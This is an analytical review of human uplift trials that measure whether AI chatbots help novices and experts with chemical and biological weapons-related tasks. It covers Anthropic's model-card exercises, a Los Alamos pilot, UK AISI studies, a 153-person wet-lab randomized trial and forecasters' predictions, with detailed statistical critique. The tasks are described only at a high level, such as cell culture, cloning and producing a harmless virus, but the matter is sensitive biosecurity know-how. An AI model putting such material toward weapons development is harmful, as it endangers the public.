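Later cards describe more exercises but report fewer numerical results. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a chemical weapons trial in which seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. It reports "significant uplift" over the internet arm but gives no scores, so a reader can't tell how large the gain was or whether it was statistically significant. In a biological exercise, each of five teams had a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced LLM user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most steps, but scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic describes no comparison teams without the model, so the evidence of uplift in this "uplift trial" is the teams' own impressions of how much the model helped.

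The same card describes a defensive task in which six teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an LLM specialist, devised ways to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic suggests that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", and calls the result its strongest evidence from any single evaluation that the model might help create novel weapons. But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

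Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and the specialists did slightly better. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the others, which suggests any remaining advantage was modest. Neither version included teams without AI, although seven of the nine participants in the second said they couldn't have finished the task without the model.

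For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports no results from an internet arm. The closest thing to a novice group was fellows with science and engineering backgrounds, who tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help. Graders rated their plans as marginally feasible, and the fellows said they had to rely on their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. It now says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that Anthropic's decision depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations, which a company under time pressure is most likely to drop.

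In 2023, Amodei warned that unguarded AI might supply every missing step by mid-2026. In the published trials, participants used unguarded versions of models from as late as June 2026, and every plan or protocol still had serious gaps. So AI had not clearly reached that point, at least for people who had a day or two to write. His weaker claim, that models would fill in more of the missing steps, seems right.

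Anthropic's statements have varied in confidence. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company's assessments show that Fable 5, the general-access counterpart of Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. In the September card, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and that it treats its models as if they do. The September wording fits the trial evidence better.

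### Other developers

Most of the published detail on developer-run trials in these two years comes from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025. It listed a trial for Anthropic and "None" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. In 2024, however, Meta had reported no significant uplift from a planning trial of its Llama 3 model. It mentioned another trial when it released Llama 4 in 2025 but gave no results.

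OpenAI and Google also strengthened their safeguards in 2025, because they too could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it took precautions anyway. Three companies reached similar decisions, but only one had published a new novice trial. This suggests that the trials mattered less to those decisions than the thresholds imply, and that benchmark scores and expert opinion were apparently enough.

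### Small samples and a developer testing its own product

With 12 people in one arm and six in the other, a difference must be about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large, for a standard two-sided test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic found a significant difference for Mythos Preview, so there was probably a real effect. But small studies that reach significance tend to overstate the effect, because a smaller estimate would have missed the cutoff. The results point in the same direction across several trials with different participants, which is better evidence than any one ratio.

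Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome. It picks the task and the threshold, decides what to publish, and withholds some results as too sensitive, though it shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. If the measured uplift is low, the company can avoid the cost of extra safeguards and complaints from legitimate biologists whose questions get blocked. A high figure also has benefits for Anthropic, because it makes its model look powerful and supports its long-standing warnings. Hiring Deloitte to write rubrics and grade plans helps, but Deloitte is a paid contractor and Anthropic still decides how to interpret the grades. The company's record is mixed. With Opus 4 it accepted stricter safeguards even though its own threshold would have let it call the result acceptable, and with Mythos Preview it used a more lenient threshold than before.

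Outsiders usually can't run these trials properly. A researcher with an ordinary account faces the same refusals as RAND's teams, and learns little about what would happen if someone stole the model or got around the filters. Even the developer's access is imperfect. Anthropic has often tested early snapshots, and found that the supposedly unguarded version of Mythos 5 occasionally withheld help on dangerous biology questions. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested Claude models before release, so an independent body could in principle run a larger trial with the safeguards off and set the threshold itself.

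## Small laboratory and government studies in 2025

The trials described so far all scored written work. Before the trial with 153 novices, the public evidence on novices doing laboratory work came from a few studies that Hong and colleagues describe as pilot-scale, short, or both.

Anthropic ran a small laboratory study in 2024 in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, though it published no success rates. It reported that everyone, including the internet-only group, did surprisingly well. That left a chatbot little room to help, so the pilot was a poor measure of uplift, but it was more informative about how well people do without AI. Anthropic took the results as a sign that tacit knowledge might hold novices back less than many people had suggested, while acknowledging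 that the protocols were fairly basic. The company then co-sponsored a larger follow-up study in the laboratory.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, published success rates for a similar pilot in December 2025. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab and randomly assigned five to each arm. The internet arm could use any non-AI material online. The LLM arm could also use ChatGPT running o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

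Participants had a harmless task, which was to get common laboratory bacteria to make proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin. The task took about three days, and each day had its own pass mark. Participants worked separately under observation and could try twice. Staff then ran a chemical analysis to check whether the bacteria had made the protein.

| | Internet arm | LLM arm |
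| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished, and the analysis found the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The preprint's text is inconsistent about the internet arm's total over two attempts. It reports one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, but gives a total of three. The results for individual participants show that two people finished on the second attempt, so three is the correct total for finishing the steps. The text may count only "one more" because the analysis found no proinsulin in one of those two samples.

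Romero-Severson and colleagues define success as detecting the protein, which makes the final count three against two. One of the ChatGPT users who finished on the first attempt failed the analysis, so the first-attempt gap also shrinks, from three against one to two against one.

### What a gap of two people is worth

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows that chance could easily have produced the first-attempt result. The test assumes that ChatGPT made no difference, so the same four people would have finished in either arm, and only the arm the computer assigned them to was random. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten people for the LLM arm. In 120 of these, the four finishers split evenly between the arms. In the other 132, one arm gets at least three of them, so a gap of two or more finishers would appear 52% of the time even if ChatGPT had no effect.

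The confirmed totals are weaker still. Five successes can't divide evenly between two arms, so a gap of at least one person was certain.

With five people per arm, only three results can reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level: 4 successes against 0, 5 against 0, and 5 against 1. If Anthropic split its eight participants evenly, only 4 against 0 would have reached it. If ChatGPT really tripled the success rate at Los Alamos, from 20% to 60%, a study with five people per arm would detect that only about one time in seven. The first-attempt risk ratio is 3, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 20, so the data are compatible with ChatGPT either halving people's chances of success or greatly increasing them.

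Some accounts of the pilot have overstated its results. In July, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". In the preprint five months later, Romero-Severson and colleagues write more cautiously that the study lacked the power to yield significant results, and that the results are "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring". They are also consistent with no uplift. A table of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a ten-person laboratory pilot with the finding "Trend favoring AI arm; underpowered", which is a generous description because the gap was only two people.

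### Lessons from running it

The pilot was more useful for its main purpose, which was to learn how to run such a study. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, because volunteers without AI could mostly complete it.

They add that this baseline isn't reliable, because staff helped people who were stuck. For instance, a specialist could help someone write another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This gave the internet arm a human expert, which is roughly what a chatbot is supposed to replace, so the help may have hidden some uplift as well as making the task look easier than it was. Second attempts also began at different points, with two of the four internet participants who tried again resuming from the second day and both ChatGPT users starting over.

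Finding a task that is both realistic and hard enough would take a huge amount of testing, so Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making a realistic one harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabeled samples. They want obstacles that people without AI would struggle to diagnose. But if researchers pick obstacles that chatbots happen to be good at, that choice will itself create the uplift they measure.

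In preparatory runs before the ten-person comparison, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, which the team expected to suit beginners. Most found it distracting and went back to reading text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this "red-button problem", but users then complained that reading its long answers slowed their work.

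*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a confident error in a laboratory can waste hours and tempt people to improvise unsafely. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. The red button is a milder error than a wrong quantity in a set of instructions, because a novice can see that the button isn't there but can't tell by looking that the quantity is wrong.

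### Description or hypothesis tests

Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power at all. They think a formal test of whether uplift occurred makes little sense because people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is so hard to measure. They would rather record how far people get at each stage, what mistakes they make and how they use the model. They recommend splitting a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In their pilot, only one internet participant reached the third day on the first attempt, so there was almost nothing to compare on that day.

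Close observation revealed details that a success rate alone would miss. Across both attempts, eight of the nine failures came on the second day, when participants had to grow the altered bacteria and get them to produce the protein, so that is where to look for any benefit from a chatbot. Observing the red-button problem also led the team to suggest a possible safeguard, in which models would refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. This might do more harm than good, since it would also frustrate students.

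The argument is much weaker as a case against statistics, because differences between people are the reason to randomize and to recruit many participants. With five people per arm, one unusually skilled employee can change the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also favors moving away from yes-or-no significance tests, but it would replace them with estimates and confidence intervals, and a useful estimate needs a large sample just as much as a test does.

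Romero-Severson and colleagues add that nobody currently needs a single go/no-go answer from these studies. This is hard to reconcile with company thresholds such as Anthropic's 2.8, which are meant to inform a decision about safeguards.

Description falls short most clearly when a study is meant to check a numerical forecast. For the larger trial, the median superforecaster predicted success rates of 8% in the internet arm and 16% in the LLM arm. With five people per arm, that forecast implies an average of 0.4 successes in the internet arm and 0.8 in the LLM arm. A forecast of no effect would imply 0.4 in both, and even careful observation couldn't distinguish the two forecasts. A standard trial needs about 260 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 16%, more than three times as many as the larger trial had. Romero-Severson and colleagues are right to doubt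 that many studies will have enough power when success is rare, but a study without it can't check the forecast.

As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the number of people in the LLM arm should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, the arm needs 100 people, which they justify by saying that researchers want to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. The rule seems shaky because a person's chance of giving up is not the same thing as their chance of succeeding, and even with 100 people, a success that happens 1% of the time has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

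Despite the slogan "description over power", Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better, other things being equal. They propose that a consortium run one or more large experiments to find where uplift occurs, then use the findings to design tests that researchers can quickly repeat on each new model. A large trial can also record every stage and every mistake, so researchers need to choose between description and power only if funding is limited.

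### The UK AI Security Institute's studies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the resources for larger studies. AISI calls human uplift studies the gold standard for measuring how helpful a model is, but finds them slow and expensive. It therefore does much of its biology testing on tasks that models do alone. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also includes findings about novices' protocol writing and hands-on work, but the evidence for the two differs greatly in quality.

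In the protocol-writing study, non-experts wrote instructions for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with frontier models as for those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols on a scale that runs to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component.

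This is strong evidence of an effect on written work. AISI doesn't give the number of participants, but if this is a 95% interval from a simple comparison of two equal groups, it would take at least 130 protocols per group to make it this narrow. The size of the effect is harder to judge because AISI doesn't give the baseline either, and the same odds ratio can describe very different gains:

| Hypothetical success rate, internet alone | Success rate with AI | Risk ratio |
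| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports the result as "almost five times more likely", which is roughly right only if very few people succeeded without AI. The article also states that AISI tested this capability in a real wet lab. AISI describes checking selected protocols to confirm that its scoring scale matched what works in practice, but it doesn't describe the non-experts carrying out their own protocols.

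AISI also notes that models can write a detailed protocol in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. A participant could therefore do well by asking a model for a protocol and submitting it. A good score obtained this way still matters for security, because people who can get workable instructions have an advantage over those who can't. But it is weak evidence of what the participant understood or could do in the lab.

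AISI reports that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an LLM, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't give the number of participants, success rates or results for a comparison group, so the finding can't establish uplift. Some of the same novices might have succeeded with the internet alone, as people did at Los Alamos.

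The link between heavier use of the model and success is also weak evidence that the model helped. AISI doesn't report randomly assigning how much people used it, and the most persistent participants may have both asked more questions and kept going until the experiment worked. In the larger trial that followed, heavier use did not clearly predict success.

AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to release more of its laboratory results, but its blog had listed no post reporting them by late October 2026. The institute also commissioned a large randomized trial of AI help with hacking tasks, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which had 157 participants.

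## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices and gave about half of them access to the leading AI models of the time. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, describes the study as the largest and longest in-person randomized trial of AI in biology. The Los Alamos pilot, by comparison, had ten participants and a three-day task. Hong and colleagues published the full results of the Active Site trial in February 2026.

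The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, where the senior author, Luca Righetti, worked at the time. The money came from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body set up by AI developers), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders about parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The AI industry therefore paid for part of the trial, but it was still more independent than a developer's test of its own model.

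### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues advertised for participants around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events, and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study. Most were undergraduates in science or engineering, and the average age was about 24. On a questionnaire about laboratory experience, the median score was 3 out of 30 in the internet arm and 4 in the LLM arm. Participants weren't typical members of the public, though. The 127 who took a standard test of non-verbal reasoning at the end averaged about 115, against a population average of 100.

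Everyone first took a four-hour course on using LLMs, which covered writing prompts and dealing with false answers. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to the internet arm and 77 to the LLM arm. The one visible difference between the arms was that 12 people in the LLM arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the internet arm. The arms had similar scores for laboratory experience and reasoning, so this difference probably mattered little. Any effect should have favored the LLM arm.

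Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. The two arms worked in separate spaces on study-supplied laptops and phones, and participants were not allowed to study the tasks at home. People in the internet arm could search, watch videos, and read forums without posting. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI-written answers in search results. People in the internet arm seem to have largely avoided LLMs. Of the 69 who answered a question about it, 65 said they had never used one during the study, two said they had done so once, and two said occasionally.

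The LLM arm had the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, so participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biology questions, so refusals were probably less of a problem than they were for RAND's teams and OpenAI's students.

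The trial had five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic material. The trial used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory with minimal instructions, and had to find out for themselves which methods to follow.

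Participants could choose what to work on, within limits. They had to pass a micropipetting warm-up, or attempt it for ten days, before starting the core tasks. Virus production was available only to those who had succeeded at cell culture, and RNA quantification became available in session 23.

Hong and colleagues gave participants code names such as "Wise Wolf" so that scorers wouldn't know who had used AI. Two couriers who knew the assignments collected the samples but took no part in scoring, and staff shuffled the samples from both arms before measuring them. The statistician and data analysts didn't know the assignments either.

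Hong and colleagues registered the trial and its main outcome before participants began. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, while the trial was under way or just over, but before learning who was in which arm. On the second day of the trial, they loosened the standard for moving on from micropipetting after many people failed it. After the last session, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the supplies they had provided made the original mark unrealistic. They also replaced their planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which works better when successes are rare. Because they did not know who was in which arm, they are unlikely to have chosen these changes to favor one.

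### What the novices completed

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, since someone who failed any of them could not have made a virus from start to finish. Four of the 77 people in the LLM arm completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet arm.

| Outcome | Internet arm | LLM arm | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
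| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

These figures include everyone in each arm, even people who quit or never began a task. The LLM arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059 on the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues had registered. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that LLM access made performance worse, would give about 0.1.

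More people produced the virus in the LLM arm than in the internet arm (14 against nine), but fewer completed all three core tasks, the main outcome (four against five). If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each arm would have managed both. The higher actual numbers suggest that a few capable people did well at everything, so the main result depends on a few people. Two more finishers in the LLM arm would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to about 1.18. Active Site also notes that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

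More than half of the novices in the internet arm learned to keep human cells alive and growing without AI or a teacher, although many biologists regard cell culture as a skill that people pick up from a mentor. This fits the view of Jia and colleagues that basic laboratory skills are easy to acquire. But more than 80% of the same novices failed at cloning, and nearly 90% failed to produce the virus. METR counts these baseline results among the trial's most useful.

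### Planned analyses and later ones

Hong and colleagues had planned the comparison across all three core tasks as their main test and the comparisons on individual tasks as secondary tests.

The researchers had also planned a supporting analysis of people who attended regularly. Participants qualified if they used their assigned resources at least once and either completed at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early. A committee that didn't know which arm each participant was in judged that 64 people in each arm qualified. Among them, 79.7% of the LLM arm and 62.5% of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture. The risk ratio was 1.28, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.63, and the p-value was 0.025, below the usual 5% threshold.

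This apparent benefit adds hardly any new evidence to the full-sample result. In the full sample, 53 people in the LLM arm and 42 in the internet arm succeeded at cell culture, compared with 51 and 40 among regular attenders. The gap is 11 people in both analyses, and it became statistically significant because the second analysis dropped 25 participants, 21 of whom had failed.

Dropping people also weakens the assurance from random assignment that the groups are comparable. Almost equal numbers failed to qualify in each group (12 and 13), which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the same kinds of people left.

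Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks. They argue that each task measures a distinct skill, so a correction would be too strict. With five tasks, the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used in 2024 would have set the significance threshold at 1%, and even the result for regular attenders would not have met it.

The time participants took to succeed is somewhat better evidence that LLMs helped with cell culture. Half of the LLM arm had succeeded within about 31 days, compared with about 45 days for the internet arm. Participants with LLMs typically needed three attempts, and the others needed four. Averaged over the whole period, participants in the LLM arm spent about six fewer days without success (interval 1 to 11 days). Hong and colleagues had planned this analysis but labeled it exploratory. They conclude that access to LLMs "did improve cell culture performance".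 That is probably true, but it is strongly worded for a secondary outcome that narrowly missed significance in the full sample.

Most of the tasks had too few successes to give a precise estimate separately, so after seeing the results, the researchers combined all five in a Bayesian model. They assumed that AI help has broadly similar effects across tasks, so the model shifts each task's estimate toward the average, with larger shifts for tasks with less data. The model also accounts for differences in ability between participants.

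In the model, access to LLMs multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's summary gives a slightly lower range, 0.69 to 2.4. The best guess is a modest benefit, but both ranges include a modest harm. The interval for the main outcome also ends at 2.62, but it describes a different quantity and the match is a coincidence.

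An estimate of the effect on a typical task can't replace an estimate for completing all three core tasks. If the AI models multiplied the chance of success at each core task by 1.42, and success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42, or nearly 2.9. The real factor would be different because success at the tasks was related, but small benefits at each stage can still combine into a larger one. Hong and colleagues write that their upper limit rules out effects above 2.6, which is reasonable for an average task if the statistical model's assumptions hold, but that limit doesn't apply to the whole sequence.

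Hong and colleagues also analyzed how far each person got through the steps of the four tasks after micropipetting, such as starting the task, requesting the right materials or completing part of the work. For each task, they estimate a probability between 81% and 96% that access to LLMs helped people get further. These probabilities don't measure how large the benefit was.

Active Site highlights that the LLM arm did better at 16 of 17 steps. But the steps aren't independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has usually completed the first four, so a small lead at the start can reappear at every later step. This makes the result much weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent.

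The LLM arm lost its early lead in the cloning task. At least 22 people in the LLM arm got part of the task right, compared with 18 in the internet arm, but only 12 in the LLM arm and 14 in the internet arm finished it. Participants could also get credit for some early steps too easily. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many LLM users who got credit for requesting the right cloning materials had used the wrong ones in their last attempt.

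### Why the main result is so uncertain

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per arm because they expected many more successes than occurred. From pilot simulations, they estimated that 53% of the internet arm would succeed at cell culture and 42% at virus production. If success at these two tasks were unrelated, 22% would succeed at both. The researchers assumed that people who were good at one would tend to be good at the other, which raised the figure to about 32%. They expected 58.5% of those people to succeed at cloning as well, which gives 18.8% for all three tasks. For the LLM arm, they expected 40.4% to succeed at all three.

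| Outcome | Internet arm, assumed | Internet arm, actual | LLM arm, assumed | LLM arm, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell culture | 53.0% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42.0% | 11.8% | 63.0% | 18.2% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

On these assumptions, about 14 people in the internet arm and 31 in the LLM arm would have completed the core tasks, and the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Only five people in the internet arm and four in the LLM arm completed them. The outside forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed also guessed too high, with median predictions of 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the LLM arm.

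The planners were also wrong about where the models would help. They expected the largest gain in cloning, some of which is done entirely on a computer, and only a small one in cell culture. The LLM arm did slightly worse than the internet arm at cloning, and its clearest advantage was in cell culture. Hong and colleagues describe success at cell culture without AI as much higher than anticipated, which is odd because their planning figure for the internet arm was almost exactly right.

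Low completion rates badly reduced the trial's statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet arm's results, they had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise in success from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. The chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 was probably lower, about one in four, with the stricter Fisher's exact test they ultimately used. With five successes in the internet arm, the LLM arm would have needed at least 13 for a statistically significant result.

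So a trial like this could easily miss a near-doubling of the success rate, and finding no significant difference doesn't show that the models had no effect. The interval for the risk ratio is compatible with the models cutting success to a quarter of its normal rate or multiplying it by 2.6. The internet arm's one extra finisher doesn't show that the models were harmful, either.

The confidence interval for the difference between the arms runs from 9.9 percentage points in favor of the internet arm to 6.9 points in favor of the LLM arm. The planners had expected a gain of 21.6 points, which is far outside that range. However, they had expected the success rate to rise by a factor of about 2.1, which is inside the interval for the risk ratio. The trial therefore gives good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable a large share of these novices to complete the core tasks, but much weaker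 evidence about whether the models doubled a small chance of success.

The distinction matters for biosecurity because risk assessors may multiply a small chance of success by the number of people who might try. Doubling that chance from 6.6% to 13.2% would then double the expected number of successes, even though most people would still fail.

Gains larger than a doubling would be easier to detect. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a possible future result, and a trial of the same size would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilots to estimate the baseline properly, or giving participants more time to finish. In May 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that a follow-up trial was due later that year.

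### How participants used the models

Software on the study's computers showed that people in the LLM arm generated anywhere from almost no text with the models to 1.4 million tokens, the chunks of text that LLMs process. Two people in that arm left within 48 hours without using a model. OpenAI's models accounted for about 42% of the tokens, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%. People in the internet arm ran more ordinary web searches, so the chatbots probably replaced some searching.

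About 40% of participants in the LLM arm never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might help a model work out what went wrong. METR cites this as a reason to think participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the researchers could count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude. It's also unclear how much additional images would have helped, since people who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

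Heavier users of the models didn't clearly do better either. With each standard deviation increase in use, the odds of success at cell culture were 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use brings more success, but the interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit. People who are stuck may also ask more questions, which would make heavy use look less helpful than it is. This result and AISI's finding that more active users were more likely to succeed are both weak evidence of what would happen if a trial required people to use the models more.

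Non-verbal reasoning was a much better predictor. Each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success at cell culture (interval 1.24 to 2.94), and the pattern was similar in both arms. Earlier experience with laboratory work or LLMs made no clear difference, though few participants had much laboratory experience.

In exit surveys, participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. This is plausible and fits the distinction between bodily skills and knowledge that people can write down. But the comparison slightly favors YouTube, because people in the LLM arm could spread their favorable ratings across several models, while YouTube had no close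 competitor.

The researchers also asked participants in the second and eighth weeks how much they thought LLMs would help with the tasks. Confidence in the models fell in the LLM arm and rose in the internet arm, which didn't have access to them. Both arms reported similar mental effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the LLM users' disappointment to the models' shortcomings rather than to the difficulty of the work. The internet arm's growing confidence is weaker evidence about the models because its members hadn't used them in the laboratory.

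## What forecasters expected from the trial, and how they revised their views

In August 2025, the month the laboratory trial ended, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them. In the resulting survey, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the trial's results. Three months later, the researchers told participants the results and surveyed them again.

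These forecasts are unusually easy to check because they are numerical and concern a specific trial. METR calls predictions recorded in advance "a very useful reference point" for interpreting such a study. The main question was what share of novices in each arm would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet arm | LLM arm | Implied ratio | Implied gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
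| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The last two columns show the ratio of the medians and the difference between them. They are only a rough guide to how much uplift the typical forecaster expected, because the median of a group's individual ratios can differ from the ratio of its medians.

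### Levels, ratios and gains

Even with only 77 people in the LLM arm, bad luck is not a believable explanation for the gap between the forecast and the observed rate. If each participant had had a 27% chance of completing the core tasks, about 21 would have finished on average. Under the binomial distribution, four or fewer would have finished in only about one trial in a million.

The forecast for the internet arm fit the result much better. If the true rate had been 12%, about nine of the 76 participants would have finished on average. Five or fewer would have finished about 9% of the time, so a result that low is only slightly unlikely.

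| Forecast treated as the true rate | Chance of 5 or fewer successes in the internet arm | Chance of 4 or fewer successes in the LLM arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 forecasters | 9% | about 1 in a million |
| Superforecasters | 43% | 0.4% |
| Virologists | about 1 in 2 million | less than 1 in 100 billion |

The superforecasters' baseline of 8% fits the data well. The virologists' baseline of 30% is about as implausible as the whole group's forecast for the LLM arm.

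These probabilities apply only to the medians. Parry and colleagues scored people on ranges as well as central guesses, and someone whose best guess was 27% might still have given a reasonable chance to a result below 10%. So although the calculation shows that 27% was the wrong rate for these novices, it doesn't show that a typical forecaster had considered 5% almost impossible.

The trial provides much less evidence about the predicted ratios. Its confidence interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the ratios implied by all three sets of medians. Even if access to LLMs had multiplied the success rate by 2.25, there would have been roughly a one in ten chance of a result at least as bad for the LLM arm as the four successes it had against five in the other arm.

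Hong and colleagues also used their Bayesian model to estimate the effect on the core sequence, and got a risk ratio of 1.32 (credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The central estimate is almost identical to the ratio implied by the virologists' medians, and the interval narrowly includes the ratio of 2.25 for all forecasters. The match with the virologists is only weak evidence that their forecasts were accurate, because the interval is wide and the researchers built the model after seeing the results.

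The forecasts look worse when uplift is measured in percentage points. The upper end of the trial's interval for the difference between the arms is a gain of 6.9 points, below the gains of 8, 10 and 15 points in the table. The trial can still be consistent with a large ratio, because the true baseline may be lower than the observed 6.6%. For instance, a rise from 4% to 9% is a ratio of 2.25 but a gain of only five points.

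Whether the forecasters "overestimated uplift" depends partly on what "uplift" means. They were clearly wrong about how many people with LLMs would finish, and probably wrong about the gain in percentage points, but they may have been right about the ratio.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast for the LLM arm combines an estimate of how many novices would succeed without AI with an estimate of how much the models would add. The virologists erred mainly on the baseline, and the superforecasters mainly on the gain from AI. The median virologist's forecast was 34.8 points too high, with 23.4 points coming from the baseline and 11.4 from the expected gain. The median superforecaster's forecast was 10.8 points too high, with 1.4 points coming from the baseline and 9.4 from the expected gain.

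Results for the individual tasks show how hard the high forecasts would have been to meet. The share of participants who completed all three core tasks can't exceed the lowest success rate for a single task, which was 11.8% in the internet arm (virus production) and 15.6% in the LLM arm (molecular cloning). Even if everyone in the LLM arm who completed molecular cloning had also completed the other two tasks, the combined rate would have fallen far short of 27% and slightly short of the superforecasters' 16%. A forecast of 30% for the internet arm implied that at least 30% would succeed at each core task.

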